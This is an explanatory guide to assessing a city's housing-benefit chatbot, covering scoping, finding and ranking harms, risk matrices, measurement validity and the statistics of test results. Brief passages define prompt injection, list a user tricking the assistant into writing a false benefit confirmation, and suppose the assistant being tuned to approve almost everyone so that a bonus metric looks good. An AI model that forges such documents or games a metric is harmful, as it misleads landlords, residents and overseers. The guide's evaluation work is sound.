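These results show what help people wanted. They don't show that it reduced errors, because no group used the tool without that help. The European Commission published guidelines on the definition of an AI system in February 2025, after data collection had ended, so some of the difficulties may have eased since.

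In the observed sessions, people also answered more confidently when their system had a clear purpose and setting, and often struggled when it was unfinished or very broad. The city should therefore describe the assistant in writing before trying to classify it, and should list foreseeable misuse separately from the intended use.

### From a use to a test scenario

Testers also need scenarios about specific people with specific problems. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026), from NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a method for developing such scenarios from a general use. The method starts with a worksheet for recording the use case, sector, users, intended outcomes, expected good and bad effects, and measures of success. The worksheet divides users into direct users, who operate the system, and indirect users, who are affected by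 its results. EnterpriseVal's list for the use case has no entry for either group.

The researchers discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from the US financial sector and came away with six uses, including support for call-centre staff. They then used the model Claude Sonnet 4 to expand these into 107 scenarios in three steps, and two members of the team reviewed the scenarios. For the housing-benefit assistant, the steps might go like this:

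1. The model proposes a title and a one-sentence description, such as "A resident who has just lost a job asks about help with rent".
2. It adds the users, outcomes, benefits, risks and measures. The resident is the direct user and their children are indirect users. One risk is that the assistant counts the lost wage as current income.
3. It writes a short story and an objective for the testers. The resident types a hurried message late at night, and the testers look for wordings that lead the assistant to count the old wage.

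People check the output after each step, so that a poor title doesn't grow into a full scenario.

The team also wrote a rubric for deciding whether a scenario is ready to use. Its eight categories cover the clarity of the use case, the completeness of the story, the quality of the objective, assumptions about attackers, missing perspectives, effects on different groups, measures of success, and less visible risks. The researchers have not yet formally tested the rubric with experts, and its published guiding questions for the objective repeat those for the use case, apparently by mistake. All six uses were internal to financial institutions, so the method has not been tried on a service for the public.

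### A scope statement for the housing-benefit assistant

The city's first draft might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Housing-benefit assistant 1.3, on the city's website |
| Model | Purchased model, snapshot of 2 November 2026, from one named host, with fixed settings |
| Instructions | Prompt version 14 |
| Data sources | The city's housing-benefit rules in force from 1 October 2026; no case files |
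| Tools | Document search only; no access to applications |
| Filters | The host's default content filter; a city filter that deletes identity numbers |
| Human checks | None before the resident reads an answer; staff review 100 conversations a week; caseworkers available in office hours |
| Intended use | Explain the rules, say whether a resident appears to qualify, and link to the application form |
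| Users | Residents, and friends or relatives who ask for them |
| Others affected | Household members, landlords and caseworkers |
| Foreseeable misuse | Residents treat an answer as a formal decision; caseworkers use it to settle a claim |
| Excluded uses | Deciding claims or appeals; advice on other benefits or on immigration |
| Retesting | Stored questions after every change; all tests after a change of model, tools or human checks |

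The entry for users doesn't mention language, so benefits staff who write test questions from this draft will probably write them all in fluent English. Suppose that 300 of the 2,000 eligible residents who ask each month write in English as a second language, and that the assistant wrongly turns away 12 of them and 8 of the other 1,700. The total is still 20 people a month, but the rate is 40 per thousand among second-language writers and about 5 per thousand among everyone else. If the city's limit is 10 per thousand, the city would probably approve the assistant after a test in fluent English, even though more than half of the people wrongly turned away would belong to a group that nobody had tested.

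Other residents may give up on English and write in their first language, which could lead the assistant to assume another country's rules. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, asked seven models 60 questions about public rules in English and Chinese, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models relied on American rules in 74.5% of their answers to English questions and on China's rules in 53.3% of their answers to Chinese questions. A resident who writes in Chinese could therefore get a fluent answer about the wrong country's benefits. The risk is probably smaller for an assistant that searches one city's rules, but the city can easily check by asking it the same questions in both languages.

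The city could correct the entry to read "residents, including those who write in English as a second language or in another language, and friends or relatives who ask for them". The test scenarios would then have to include such residents. If the city instead listed other languages under excluded uses, people would still type in them, so the assistant would need to recognise those messages and pass them to a caseworker.

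## How are the likely harms found and ranked?

Once the city has described its assistant, it has to work out whom the assistant could hurt and how. A usable entry in the list names a person, an event and a result, for example "an eligible resident reads that they do not qualify and never applies". "Misinformation" is too broad to estimate or test. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) gave a similar instruction to teams listing the risks of a companion chatbot. The researchers considered "mental health" too vague for a developer to act on, but a sycophantic relationship with the chatbot specific enough.

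A grid with the affected groups down the side and the ways the system can fail along the top helps assessors avoid overlooking harms. In each cell, they ask what that failure would do to that group. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) partly automates this exercise. According to *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment* (Zhang, Skoric and Sileno, 2024), a language model adds groups that the user may have forgotten and writes a short story for each cell, and then the model and paid online volunteers name the harms in the story. The grid's columns include wrong refusals, wrong approvals, single mistakes and repeated ones.

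In the city's grid, the cell for residents and wrong refusals contains the harm the city already fears. The cell for caseworkers and repeated wrong approvals contains a less obvious harm. People whom the assistant wrongly approved come to the housing office, and a caseworker has to tell them it was a mistake.

### Three places to start

Assessors who start with an empty grid may list only the harms that already worry them. Published methods instead start from a general list of risks, the system's outputs, or a record of past incidents.

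Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, start from a general list of risks and use questionnaires to pick out those that may apply to a use of a foundation model, a general-purpose model like the one the city bought. They took five risks from a list published by IBM: hallucination, toxic output, personal information in data, breach of the model's terms of use, and prompt injection, in which a user words a message to override the system's instructions. Five AI risk researchers then stated fourteen conditions under which these risks might matter. The team turned the conditions into questions for the people most likely to know the answers. The project's owner describes the use, and a data scientist looks up what the supplier has published about the model. After both steps, someone checks that the model's terms permit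 the use.

Piorkowski and colleagues use the example of a chat assistant in a visitor centre. Outsiders, some of whom may be malicious, can type messages to it and see its replies, so prompt injection goes on the list of potential risks. It would go on the list for the city's assistant too. They would also keep toxic output on the list unless the supplier's documents say that the training data was screened for abusive content. Suppliers often publish little about their training data, so the questionnaire may filter out few of the model's risks.

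If the city later uses the same model to draft press notices, it can keep its answers about the model and redo only those about the use and its setting. But the method only identifies potential risks, which a person still has to review. Piorkowski and colleagues do not cover ranking or effects on jobs, communities and the environment, and they report no trial with users. The general risk terms can also miss a harm. If an assistant accurately quotes last year's income limit from an old document, it has not hallucinated, but the resident still loses the benefit.

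The engineers' association IEEE is drafting a recommended practice on AI risk, P3396, that starts from what a system produces. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, explain the reasoning. They separate process risks, which come from how people build and run a system, from outcome risks, which come from what it produces, and they give priority to outcome risks. A system with perfect paperwork can still give harmful advice. They sort outputs into four types:

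- Perception-level information, such as a synthetic photograph or voice, can make people believe they have witnessed something that never happened.
- Knowledge-level information, such as an answer or a summary, can be false, so the main concern is accuracy.
- Decisions and action plans can hurt people who follow them or are subject to them, so the main concerns are safety and fairness.
- Control tokens, such as passwords, access keys and commands, can let someone into a system or set off an action, so the main concerns are security and privacy.

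A single reply can contain both knowledge, such as "The income limit is 2,100 euros a month", and something closer to a decision, such as "You do not appear to qualify". The city would measure accuracy for both. For the second, it would also check whether mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. Tong and colleagues would want the city to test that advice in its own setting and involve a person where the stakes are high.

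This approach quickly identifies the wrongful refusal but is less convincing on who should prevent it. Tong and colleagues expect users to check important answers with a trusted source, but a resident who asks the city's own website probably thinks they are already consulting one. The type of output is also a poor guide to severity, since a wrong opening hour and a wrong income limit both count as knowledge. Some harms don't depend on the output at all. For example, a resident who types in a diagnosis has disclosed it to the city whatever the assistant replies.

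Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, look for harms that have already happened elsewhere. Their collection holds 2,034 AI incidents and 10,443 products. The language model GPT-4o classifies every product and incident by eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of application and the intended users. A formula then scores how relevant incident I is to product P:

score(P, I) = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

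Each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't. The number s measures how similar their descriptions are, each β is a weight learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. A shared type of technology has the largest weight of the eight features (1.178), and the weight for a shared group of users is about half that (0.650). The tool shows the five incidents with the highest scores. For each one, a language model writes a scenario in which something similar happens with the new product and suggests how to prevent it.

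For an email marketing product, the formula selected a case in which researchers had used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler method that compared only the descriptions selected a dangerous challenge that Amazon's Alexa had suggested to a user. GPT-4o rated the formula's choice as more relevant in 212 of 246 such pairs. GPT-4o had also rated the examples used to train the formula, so the result may partly reflect GPT-4o's biases. One of the study's researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which reduces this concern about bias.

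If the city looked at past incidents, it would probably find New York's chatbot and its advice to landlords. But past incidents are a poor guide to wrongful refusals, which residents seldom recognise and so seldom report.

Each starting point contributes something different to the city's list:

| Harm | Who bears it | Where the city would most easily find it |
|---|---|---|
| An eligible resident reads that they do not qualify and never applies | The resident and their household | The system's outputs |
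| A resident reads that they qualify, signs a lease and then gets no benefit | The resident and the landlord | The system's outputs |
| A user tricks the assistant into writing a false confirmation of benefit and shows it to a landlord | The landlord | A general list |
| Stored conversations leak | Residents who typed in their income or illnesses | A general list |
| The assistant tells a landlord that they may turn away tenants on benefits | Tenants who never used the assistant | Past incidents |
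| The city closes its telephone line because the assistant is cheaper | Residents without internet access | None of the three |

The last harm can occur even if nothing in the assistant fails, so a search for faults would miss it. The city would be more likely to hear about it from residents who use the telephone line.

I expect the outputs to be the city's best starting point, with the other two as checks for what it missed. This is a judgement, because none of the three teams tested its method against the other two.

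### Scoring likelihood and severity

The city can't test for every harm with equal care, so it has to rank them. The Australian government's *Inherent risk assessment*, part of the guidance for its AI impact assessment tool, is a typical procedure. For each category of risk, assessors choose a likelihood and a consequence from sets of written descriptions. They look up the combination in a matrix, which gives the rating, and then explain their choice. (The grids described earlier set the depth of a whole assessment, whereas this matrix compares the risks within one.)

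Assessors start with the inherent risk, which the guidance defines as the risk with only the standard controls in place. Residual risk is what remains after the agency adds new controls. Elsewhere, "inherent risk" often means the risk with no controls at all, so assessors should agree on the definition before they compare ratings.

Suppose the city's standard controls leave 20 wrongful refusals a month, and it considers having a caseworker read every refusal before the resident sees it. If caseworkers caught 14 of the 20, the residual risk would be 6 wrongful refusals a month. The harm would happen less often but would be just as severe for those six residents. That figure is a forecast until someone measures how many errors the caseworkers catch. If the city enters the residual rating as though the control already worked, it may approve the assistant based on a control that is only planned.

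Two of the guidance's rules favour caution. Assessors choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree, and the highest rating in any category becomes the overall rating. Under the second rule, one high rating makes the overall rating high even if the other seven are low. A system with one high rating therefore gets the same overall rating as a system with six high ratings, so the city should keep the separate ratings as well. The guidance asks assessors to consider the views of marginalised groups, and warns that assessors may lack the experience to appreciate the risks those groups face.

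### When the scores give the wrong order

Some organisations replace the written ratings with scores from 1 to 5 and multiply them. This can put harms in the wrong order. Suppose the city compares two harms that would cost it money. Harm X is a leak of stored conversations, and harm Y is a breakdown that forces the city to hire extra telephone staff.

| | Likelihood score | Severity score | Product | Chance in a year | Cost if it happens | Expected loss |
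|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm X | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5% | 2,000,000 euros | 100,000 euros |
| Harm Y | 4 | 3 | 12 | 40% | 50,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

Y has the higher score, but X has five times the expected loss. The scores are ordinal, so they show the order of the harms but not how far apart they are. X costs 40 times as much as Y, but its severity score is only 5 against 3. Multiplying the scores treats a 4 as twice as much as a 2, which an ordinal scale doesn't justify. Adding them gives both harms a 7, so it doesn't rank X higher either. Addition would work if every step on both scales multiplied the underlying figure by the same amount, such as ten, but there is rarely any guarantee of this with scales that run from "minor" to "severe".

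In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a risk matrix can rate the smaller of two risks higher and can put very different risks in the same cell. The problem is worst when the frequent harms are mild and the severe ones are rare. In that situation, Cox argued, a matrix can be "worse than useless", because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Pan and colleagues observed much the same pattern of frequency and severity in the failures of AI agents.

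Cox also objected that the inputs are ambiguous. For the city's assistant, one assessor might consider a single eligible resident, who has a 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, and score the likelihood as 1. Another might consider a month in which 2,000 eligible residents ask, so that at least one wrongful refusal is practically certain, and score it as 5. The two agree on the facts but are scoring different events, so the scale has to state whether the likelihood is per person, per month or per year.

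A ranking in euros can also miss harms, because it depends on whose losses are counted. If each of the 240 residents wrongly turned away in a year loses 2,400 euros of benefit, together they lose 576,000 euros, almost six times the expected loss from X. But the refusals would appear as a saving in the city's accounts, because the city would pay out less benefit.

There is still a reasonable case for keeping the matrix. Before launch, the city may have no data to support an estimate such as 5%, and writing one down would make a guess look more reliable than it is. Some harms, such as humiliation or the loss of a chance to appeal, have no obvious price. A matrix also lets people without statistical training sort thirty harms in an afternoon, and it makes them consider both likelihood and severity. Cox himself concluded that people should use matrices with caution and explain the judgements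 behind them.

The city could therefore use a matrix to sort the harms first, giving each level a number or range where possible and not multiplying the scores. It could then estimate actual frequencies and losses for the harms near the top and for any that are rare but severe. A leak with a likelihood score of 2 would be included because of its severity, wherever the matrix ranked it.

### Do aids help people find more harms?

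A harm has to be listed before it can be ranked. Researchers have tried several aids for finding harms, but they have measured different results: whether people list more harms, list harms that others rate more highly, or feel more confident. An aid could improve any of these without helping people foresee the harms that later occur.

Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest test of whether people list more harms, reported in *Farsight*. Farsight is a tool for people who are trying out prompts for a new AI application. It shows them reports of related incidents and has a language model suggest uses, affected people and harms, which they can edit. The researchers assigned 42 people to three groups of 14, at random as far as their schedules allowed. One group used Farsight, another used a simpler version of it, and the third used a written guide that combined Microsoft's advice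 on anticipating harms with a list of 20 categories.

Everyone first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then used their aid on a toxic text classifier, and finally listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. Between the first list and the last, the average number of harms listed rose by 2.42 among people who had used Farsight and by 3.00 among those who had used the simpler version. It fell by 0.14 among those who had used the guide. Every group had some form of aid, but the lack of improvement in the guide group suggests that practice alone did little.

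When looking for harms, most participants at first began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. After using an aid, more of them began by asking who would use the feature and for what. For the city, this would mean starting with a resident who has just lost a job and gets the wrong answer, rather than with a search that returns the wrong document.

Govers and colleagues studied teams in 15 workshops. They used five workshops, with 28 people, to help design an AI assistant for brainstorming. In the other ten, with 54 people, they compared teams that had the assistant with teams that didn't. Teams listed the benefits and risks of either a companion chatbot or a medical system for allocating kidneys, along with ways to reduce the risks.

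With AI, the chatbot teams listed 96 risks, against 80 without it. The kidney teams listed 46 against 42. The gains were larger for benefits and for ways to reduce risks, so the headline figure of 48% more ideas for the chatbot overstates the help with finding harms, where the gain was 20%. (For the kidney system, the paper's text gives a gain of 22% in all ideas, but its published counts are 138 against 98, which is 41%.)

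Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI. Teams mostly turned to it when they had run out of ideas or time, and they disliked an early version that interrupted them with suggestions. The researchers noticed that the risks people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the AI's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. The city could likewise ask benefits staff and residents first what harms they foresee, and ask a model only when they get stuck.

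A template can influence which concerns people prioritize as well as help them identify harms. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute class in which 38 students acted as scientists, product managers and user representatives. Each team filled in one of three impact assessment templates, from the US government, the Canadian government or Microsoft, for an imagined video chatbot. The students named their main concerns before and after the exercise. Half changed their minds about which value was most urgent, and some raised effects, such as job losses, that no student had ranked first beforehand.

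The five students who newly named stereotyping as a concern had all used Microsoft's template. Several students who had used the American template began to worry about children. In both cases the template had a question about that subject. Discussion alone would hardly explain why the new concerns matched the templates, although there was no group without a template, and 80 minutes of discussion might have changed people's minds anyway. If the city's template has no question about residents who write in a second language, its assessors may well forget them.

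### Are the extra harms any good?

To check whether longer lists were just padded, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues had seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rate all 989 harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid each harm came from. The average ratings did not change significantly after any of the aids. The researchers took this to mean that people had listed more harms of the same quality, which would be useful because a longer list of equal quality contains a larger number of serious harms. But the raters barely agreed with one another, so the ratings could easily have missed a real rise or fall in quality.

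Govers and colleagues found that risks from teams with AI were rated higher than those from teams without it, but only for the chatbot. Five people with legal or AI engineering jobs rated each idea. For the chatbot, risks from teams with AI scored 3.86 out of 5 for plausibility and 3.56 for severity, against 3.56 and 3.30 for teams without it. For the kidney system, neither rating differed significantly, although the risks from teams with AI were more specific to that use. The design implies that only three teams with AI and three without assessed the chatbot, and only two of each assessed the kidney system, so one unusually good team could account for much of a difference.

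The housing-benefit assistant resembles both cases. It is a chatbot, which most people understand, but its worst mistakes depend on benefit rules that few people know. The team used GPT-4.1 in the summer of 2025, and a current model might do better on specialised subjects.

Padding is a particular problem with fully automatic lists. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt AHA! with GPT-3.5 and checked whether each entry was plausible, actually harmful and relevant to the person named. After they excluded stories that made no sense, 93.7% of the entries passed, close to the 93% reported for AHA! itself. But when they used the model to rate how likely and how severe the harms were, it rated almost all of them "high". The city would get a long list without a useful ranking. Newer models may rank better, but the city would need to check that on harms whose frequency it already knows.

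In the original AHA! study, Buçinca and colleagues interviewed nine responsible AI professionals, who found harms using the tool that they believed they would otherwise have missed. They also said the tool may replace thinking up harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. The researchers collected opinions and did not compare the professionals' lists with lists made without the tool.

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, developed a report template with 20 practitioners and compliance experts, then filled it in for an app that assists with meetings. Thirteen people read this report and a baseline report, and rated the new one as more complete and broader in its coverage of impacts. But the baseline contained the same risks under different headings, and its main omission was the section on benefits. The study therefore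 shows that people preferred the new layout and content, but it does not show that the template helps anyone find harms. The published ages, degrees and specialisms of the eight practitioners who rated the reports match those of eight people who had helped to design the template, so either the table contains a mistake or these people were rating their own work.

### Confidence, and the harms that later occur

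Aids can change how people feel about a system as well as what they know about it. In the chatbot workshops, people who had used AI rated their confidence in carrying out assessments at 3.80 out of 5, against 3.03 for those who hadn't. They were also less anxious and more comfortable recommending the chatbot to a friend, even though their teams had listed more risks. Their ideas for reducing those risks may have reassured them, but nobody had tested whether the ideas would work. One participant said that under time pressure the team became "less critical of what the tool said". For the kidney system, using AI made no significant difference to confidence or anxiety.

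In the classroom study, by contrast, students' average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5, and their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests on these small changes. They suggest that the templates may have raised concern because they focus on what can go wrong.

The evidence for RiskLens so far is mainly that people like the result. Tang and colleagues asked 21 graduate students and researchers to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool, and revise the plan if they wished. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 qualities in the questionnaire, including completeness, rigour and confidence. However, the study had no comparison group, and no independent person rated the plans. People who have just spent an hour or more improving something often rate it more highly, even if the tool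 they used didn't help. One participant said that the incident reports made a rating "feel more defensible". Having a source to cite is a real benefit, but it doesn't ensure that the rating is correct.

None of these studies followed a system after launch to see which of the listed harms occurred. Tang and colleagues trained the RiskLens formula on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. GPT-4o preferred the formula's choice of incident for 128 of them. This shows that the matching still worked on newer products, but the test did not check whether those products went on to cause similar harm.

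Such a check is difficult because when a team foresees a harm and prevents it, its forecast will look wrong. The city can partly solve this problem by writing down two forecasts for each important harm, such as 6 wrongful refusals a month with the planned controls and 20 without them. After launch, it could check a random sample of conversations against the rules and record the errors that caseworkers catch. If the sample suggested 18 wrongful refusals a month and caseworkers had caught only 2, the city would know that its estimate of the assistant's errors was about right but that it had overestimated how many of them caseworkers would catch.

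## How is a feared harm turned into something that can be measured?

The city can't yet count the wrongful refusals it fears, because they can take different forms. The assistant might say "you do not qualify", quote the wrong income limit and leave the resident to conclude that they don't qualify, or say "you may not qualify, please call the office". Before testing, the city has to decide which of these answers count as wrongful refusals, who will judge them and which conversations the judges will read.

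Social scientists have had to measure ideas such as democracy and media bias for decades, even though people define them differently and nobody can observe them directly. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a four-level method from social science to generative AI. Evaluators start with a broad concept, which covers everything people might mean by a word. They narrow it to an explicit definition, which specifies what they would have to observe. They then use the definition to build a measuring instrument, such as instructions for graders or a program that classifies text. Finally, they apply the instrument to cases to get measurements.

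*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) extends the method by expressing every task as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Evaluators then have to be as explicit about the amount, the instances and the population as they are about the concept.

### From "demeaning" to a count

Chouldechova and colleagues use the example of ChatSearch, an imaginary search engine that answers in conversation. Red teaming has shown that it can stereotype or demean people, and its makers set out to measure how often its responses to queries from typical users contain stereotyping.

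Wallach and colleagues explain in more detail how to measure demeaning text. Evaluators first choose which social groups to consider, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then use research in fields such as sociolinguistics to identify patterns in demeaning text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. Finally, they count how often each pattern occurs in a response and add up the counts.

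They decide who will do the counting only after this. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns, members of the groups know from experience what demeans them, and crowdworkers are cheapest but may need more training. The people counting need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a trial run to find the ambiguities.

The choice of instance can change the result. A response that lists insults about older people looks demeaning by itself, but less so if the user had asked which words to avoid. The choice of population matters even more. If the makers of ChatSearch reused their red-teaming conversations, they would greatly overestimate how often ordinary users see demeaning responses, because the testers were trying to provoke such responses.

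Evaluators often go straight from the broad concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers, who received only a general definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves whether a factually true generalisation about a group counts as one, and may have disagreed.

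For the city, the four levels might look like this:

| Level | ChatSearch | Housing-benefit assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Demeaning answers | Wrongful refusal |
| Explicit definition | Responses that contain any of the listed patterns about the chosen groups | Answers from which a resident who qualifies under the current rules would conclude that they do not |
| Instrument | Trained annotators, guidelines and a rule for adding up the counts | Caseworkers, a grading sheet and the correct result for each question |
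| Cases | A random sample of responses to typical users | The assistant's answers to 600 questions about eligibility |

Under this definition, "you may not qualify, please call the office" counts as a wrongful refusal if residents would take it as a no. The city should decide this before grading starts and put the example on the grading sheet. A tenants' group can object to a definition written in plain language, but it could hardly challenge grading software. Wallach and colleagues consider this a main advantage of writing the definition separately.

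### Checking that the measure is valid

Caseworkers could apply this definition consistently and still miss much of the harm. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence about validity, four of which lead to tests the city could easily run.

Content validity is the extent to which a definition and its instrument cover the important parts of the concept. For ChatSearch, people with disabilities might point out that the list of patterns doesn't include calling them "inspirational". The city could ask benefits advisers and residents to list every way an eligible person might leave the chat believing they don't qualify, then check that the grading sheet covers each one. An adviser might mention answers that don't rule the resident out but list a required document that the resident doesn't have.

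Convergent validity is how well a measure agrees with other measures of the same or a similar concept. During a trial, the city could telephone 50 eligible residents after their chats and ask whether they now think they qualify. If several say no after receiving an answer that the caseworkers graded as harmless, the grading sheet fails to detect some refusals. Ideally, the second measure would already be validated, but the city is unlikely to find one that is.

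Predictive validity is the extent to which a measure predicts a separate outcome that it should be related to. If the caseworkers are identifying real refusals, the residents in those cases should apply for the benefit less often than eligible residents who received correct answers. The city could compare the two groups' applications in the weeks after a trial. It would have to contact the wrongly refused residents as soon as it identified them, so it could use only applications made before then.

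Consequential validity concerns the effects of using a measure. If a company uses its measure of demeaning text to suppress such text, it may also block useful answers to members of a group who want advice on writing about their own experiences. If the city pays its supplier a bonus for a low rate of wrongful refusals, the supplier may make the assistant tell almost everyone that they qualify. To test for this, the city could count wrongful approvals before and after it introduces the bonus.

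### How often do benchmarks have this support?

Many published benchmarks have little evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4%) presented any evidence of validity, and this could be as little as the designers' suggestion that their benchmark better captured what users want. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. These percentages are approximate, because agreement was only moderate when a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles.

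Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and over a third took at least some of their questions from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues warn about using questions from maths exams that ban calculators. Examiners choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder ones. The city would have the same problem if it took its test questions from a training manual for caseworkers.

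Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. On a pass-or-fail benchmark, a wrong opening time and a wrong income limit would each count as one failure.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, left out eight benchmarks for technical reasons and compared the rankings. Rankings from benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same safety concept, such as bias, often agreed weakly or not at all.

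Models' accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, correlated more closely with their results on reasoning benchmarks than with their results on other bias benchmarks. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. This accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. A city that relied on this score could buy a model that reasons well and still know very little about how it treats residents who write in a second language.

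The scoring method also mattered. Two benchmarks were more likely to produce similar rankings if they used the same format, such as multiple choice or grading by another model, than if they measured the same concept. Desai and colleagues do not treat weak agreement as proof of bad design, because "bias" may cover several things that need not occur together. This gives the city a reason to ask which kind of bias a benchmark measures.

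Benchmarks for agents can have cruder faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, seven of which had flawed tasks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

A benchmark may be valid even if no evidence of its validity has been published, and it may be valid for another use but not for the city's. Either way, the city would have to gather its own evidence before relying on the score.

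### What 12 wrongful refusals in 600 questions can show

Suppose the city draws 600 questions at random from the messages about eligibility that residents sent to its housing office last year. Caseworkers determine the correct answer to each. The assistant then answers all 600 and wrongly refuses 12, or 2%.

The city already knows how the assistant did on its 600 questions, but it wants to know how well the assistant will answer the residents who ask next month. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the agency's guidance on the statistics of benchmark evaluations in February 2026, distinguishes these two measures. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar questions that the test questions came from. Evaluators often report one figure without stating which they mean.

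Another 600 questions would probably give a slightly different rate, so the city needs a range as well as an estimate. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 such samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice when the harm is rare. It contains every true rate p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. With p̂ = 0.02 and n = 600, the interval runs from about 1.1% to 3.5%. A simpler formula, which many people learn first, puts p̂ in place of p under the square root. It fails when the harm doesn't occur in the sample. For 0 refusals in 60 questions, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if the city could be certain that nobody would ever be refused. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6%.

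If all 5,000 monthly questions are about eligibility, the city should expect roughly 57 to 173 wrongful refusals a month, with a best estimate of 100, compared with the 20 it had assumed before testing.

NIST also recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates each question's difficulty along with each system's ability. It can give narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. NIST demonstrated it with 22 language models on three benchmarks. For one assistant that answers each question once, the Wilson interval is probably enough.

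The city might learn more by asking each question several times. NIST points out that systems with the same average can fail in different ways. The models it tested scored about 83% both on reading simple tables and on spotting logical fallacies. A model tended to get a given table question consistently right or consistently wrong, while its answers to the same fallacy question varied more. If the assistant refuses the same 12 questions every time, the city can look for what they have in common, perhaps a rule about part-time income. If it refuses different questions each time, any eligible resident could be refused.

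(A separate NIST draft, AI 800-2, deals with the work around the statistics. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it has three stages: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.)

### How sampling changes the answer

Of the 600 questions, 60 came from people who write in English as a second language. The assistant wrongly refused 5 of these and 7 of the other 540:

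| Questions from | Wrongful refusals | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language writers | 5 of 60 | 8.3% | 3.6% to 18.1% |
| Everyone else | 7 of 540 | 1.3% | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| All residents | 12 of 600 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.5% |

The interval for second-language writers is wide because there are only 60 questions, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the 12 refusals had fallen at random among the 600 questions, five or more would have been among these 60 only about 4 times in 1,000. The comparison is more convincing if the city planned it before the test. If it had compared twenty groups and reported only the largest gap, a difference of this size would be less surprising.

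The overall rate depends on the share of messages that second-language writers send. They sent 10% of the 600 messages, but they may use the chat assistant more than they use email. If the two groups' rates stay the same, the overall rate is 2.4% when second-language writers send 15% of the chat questions and 3.1% when they send 25%. The interval of 1.1% to 3.5% doesn't account for this. It covers only chance variation in the sample of last year's messages, which may come from different people than the chat questions will.

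The city could collect more questions from second-language writers, say 300, and weight them properly in the overall rate. If the assistant refused 25 of the 300, the rate would still be 8.3%, but the interval would narrow to between 5.7% and 12.0%. Having a language model play the residents would be cheaper but riskier. Caban cites a study in which an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

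Yu and colleagues show how much the mix of questions can matter. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to decline by how common such requests are in real conversations. The model Claude 3 Haiku declined 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so its failure rate was about seven times as high for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were also more than a hundred times as common. By this formula, the model would fail to decline a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries, and a sexual one about once in 110. (The published figure for sexual content is much lower and doesn't follow from the formula.)

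### How wording changes the answer

The wording of the test questions matters too. When a resident writes "lost my job can i get help w rent", the assistant should reply by asking about income and household size. If it refuses to help, a test that contains only complete questions written by caseworkers will miss the error.

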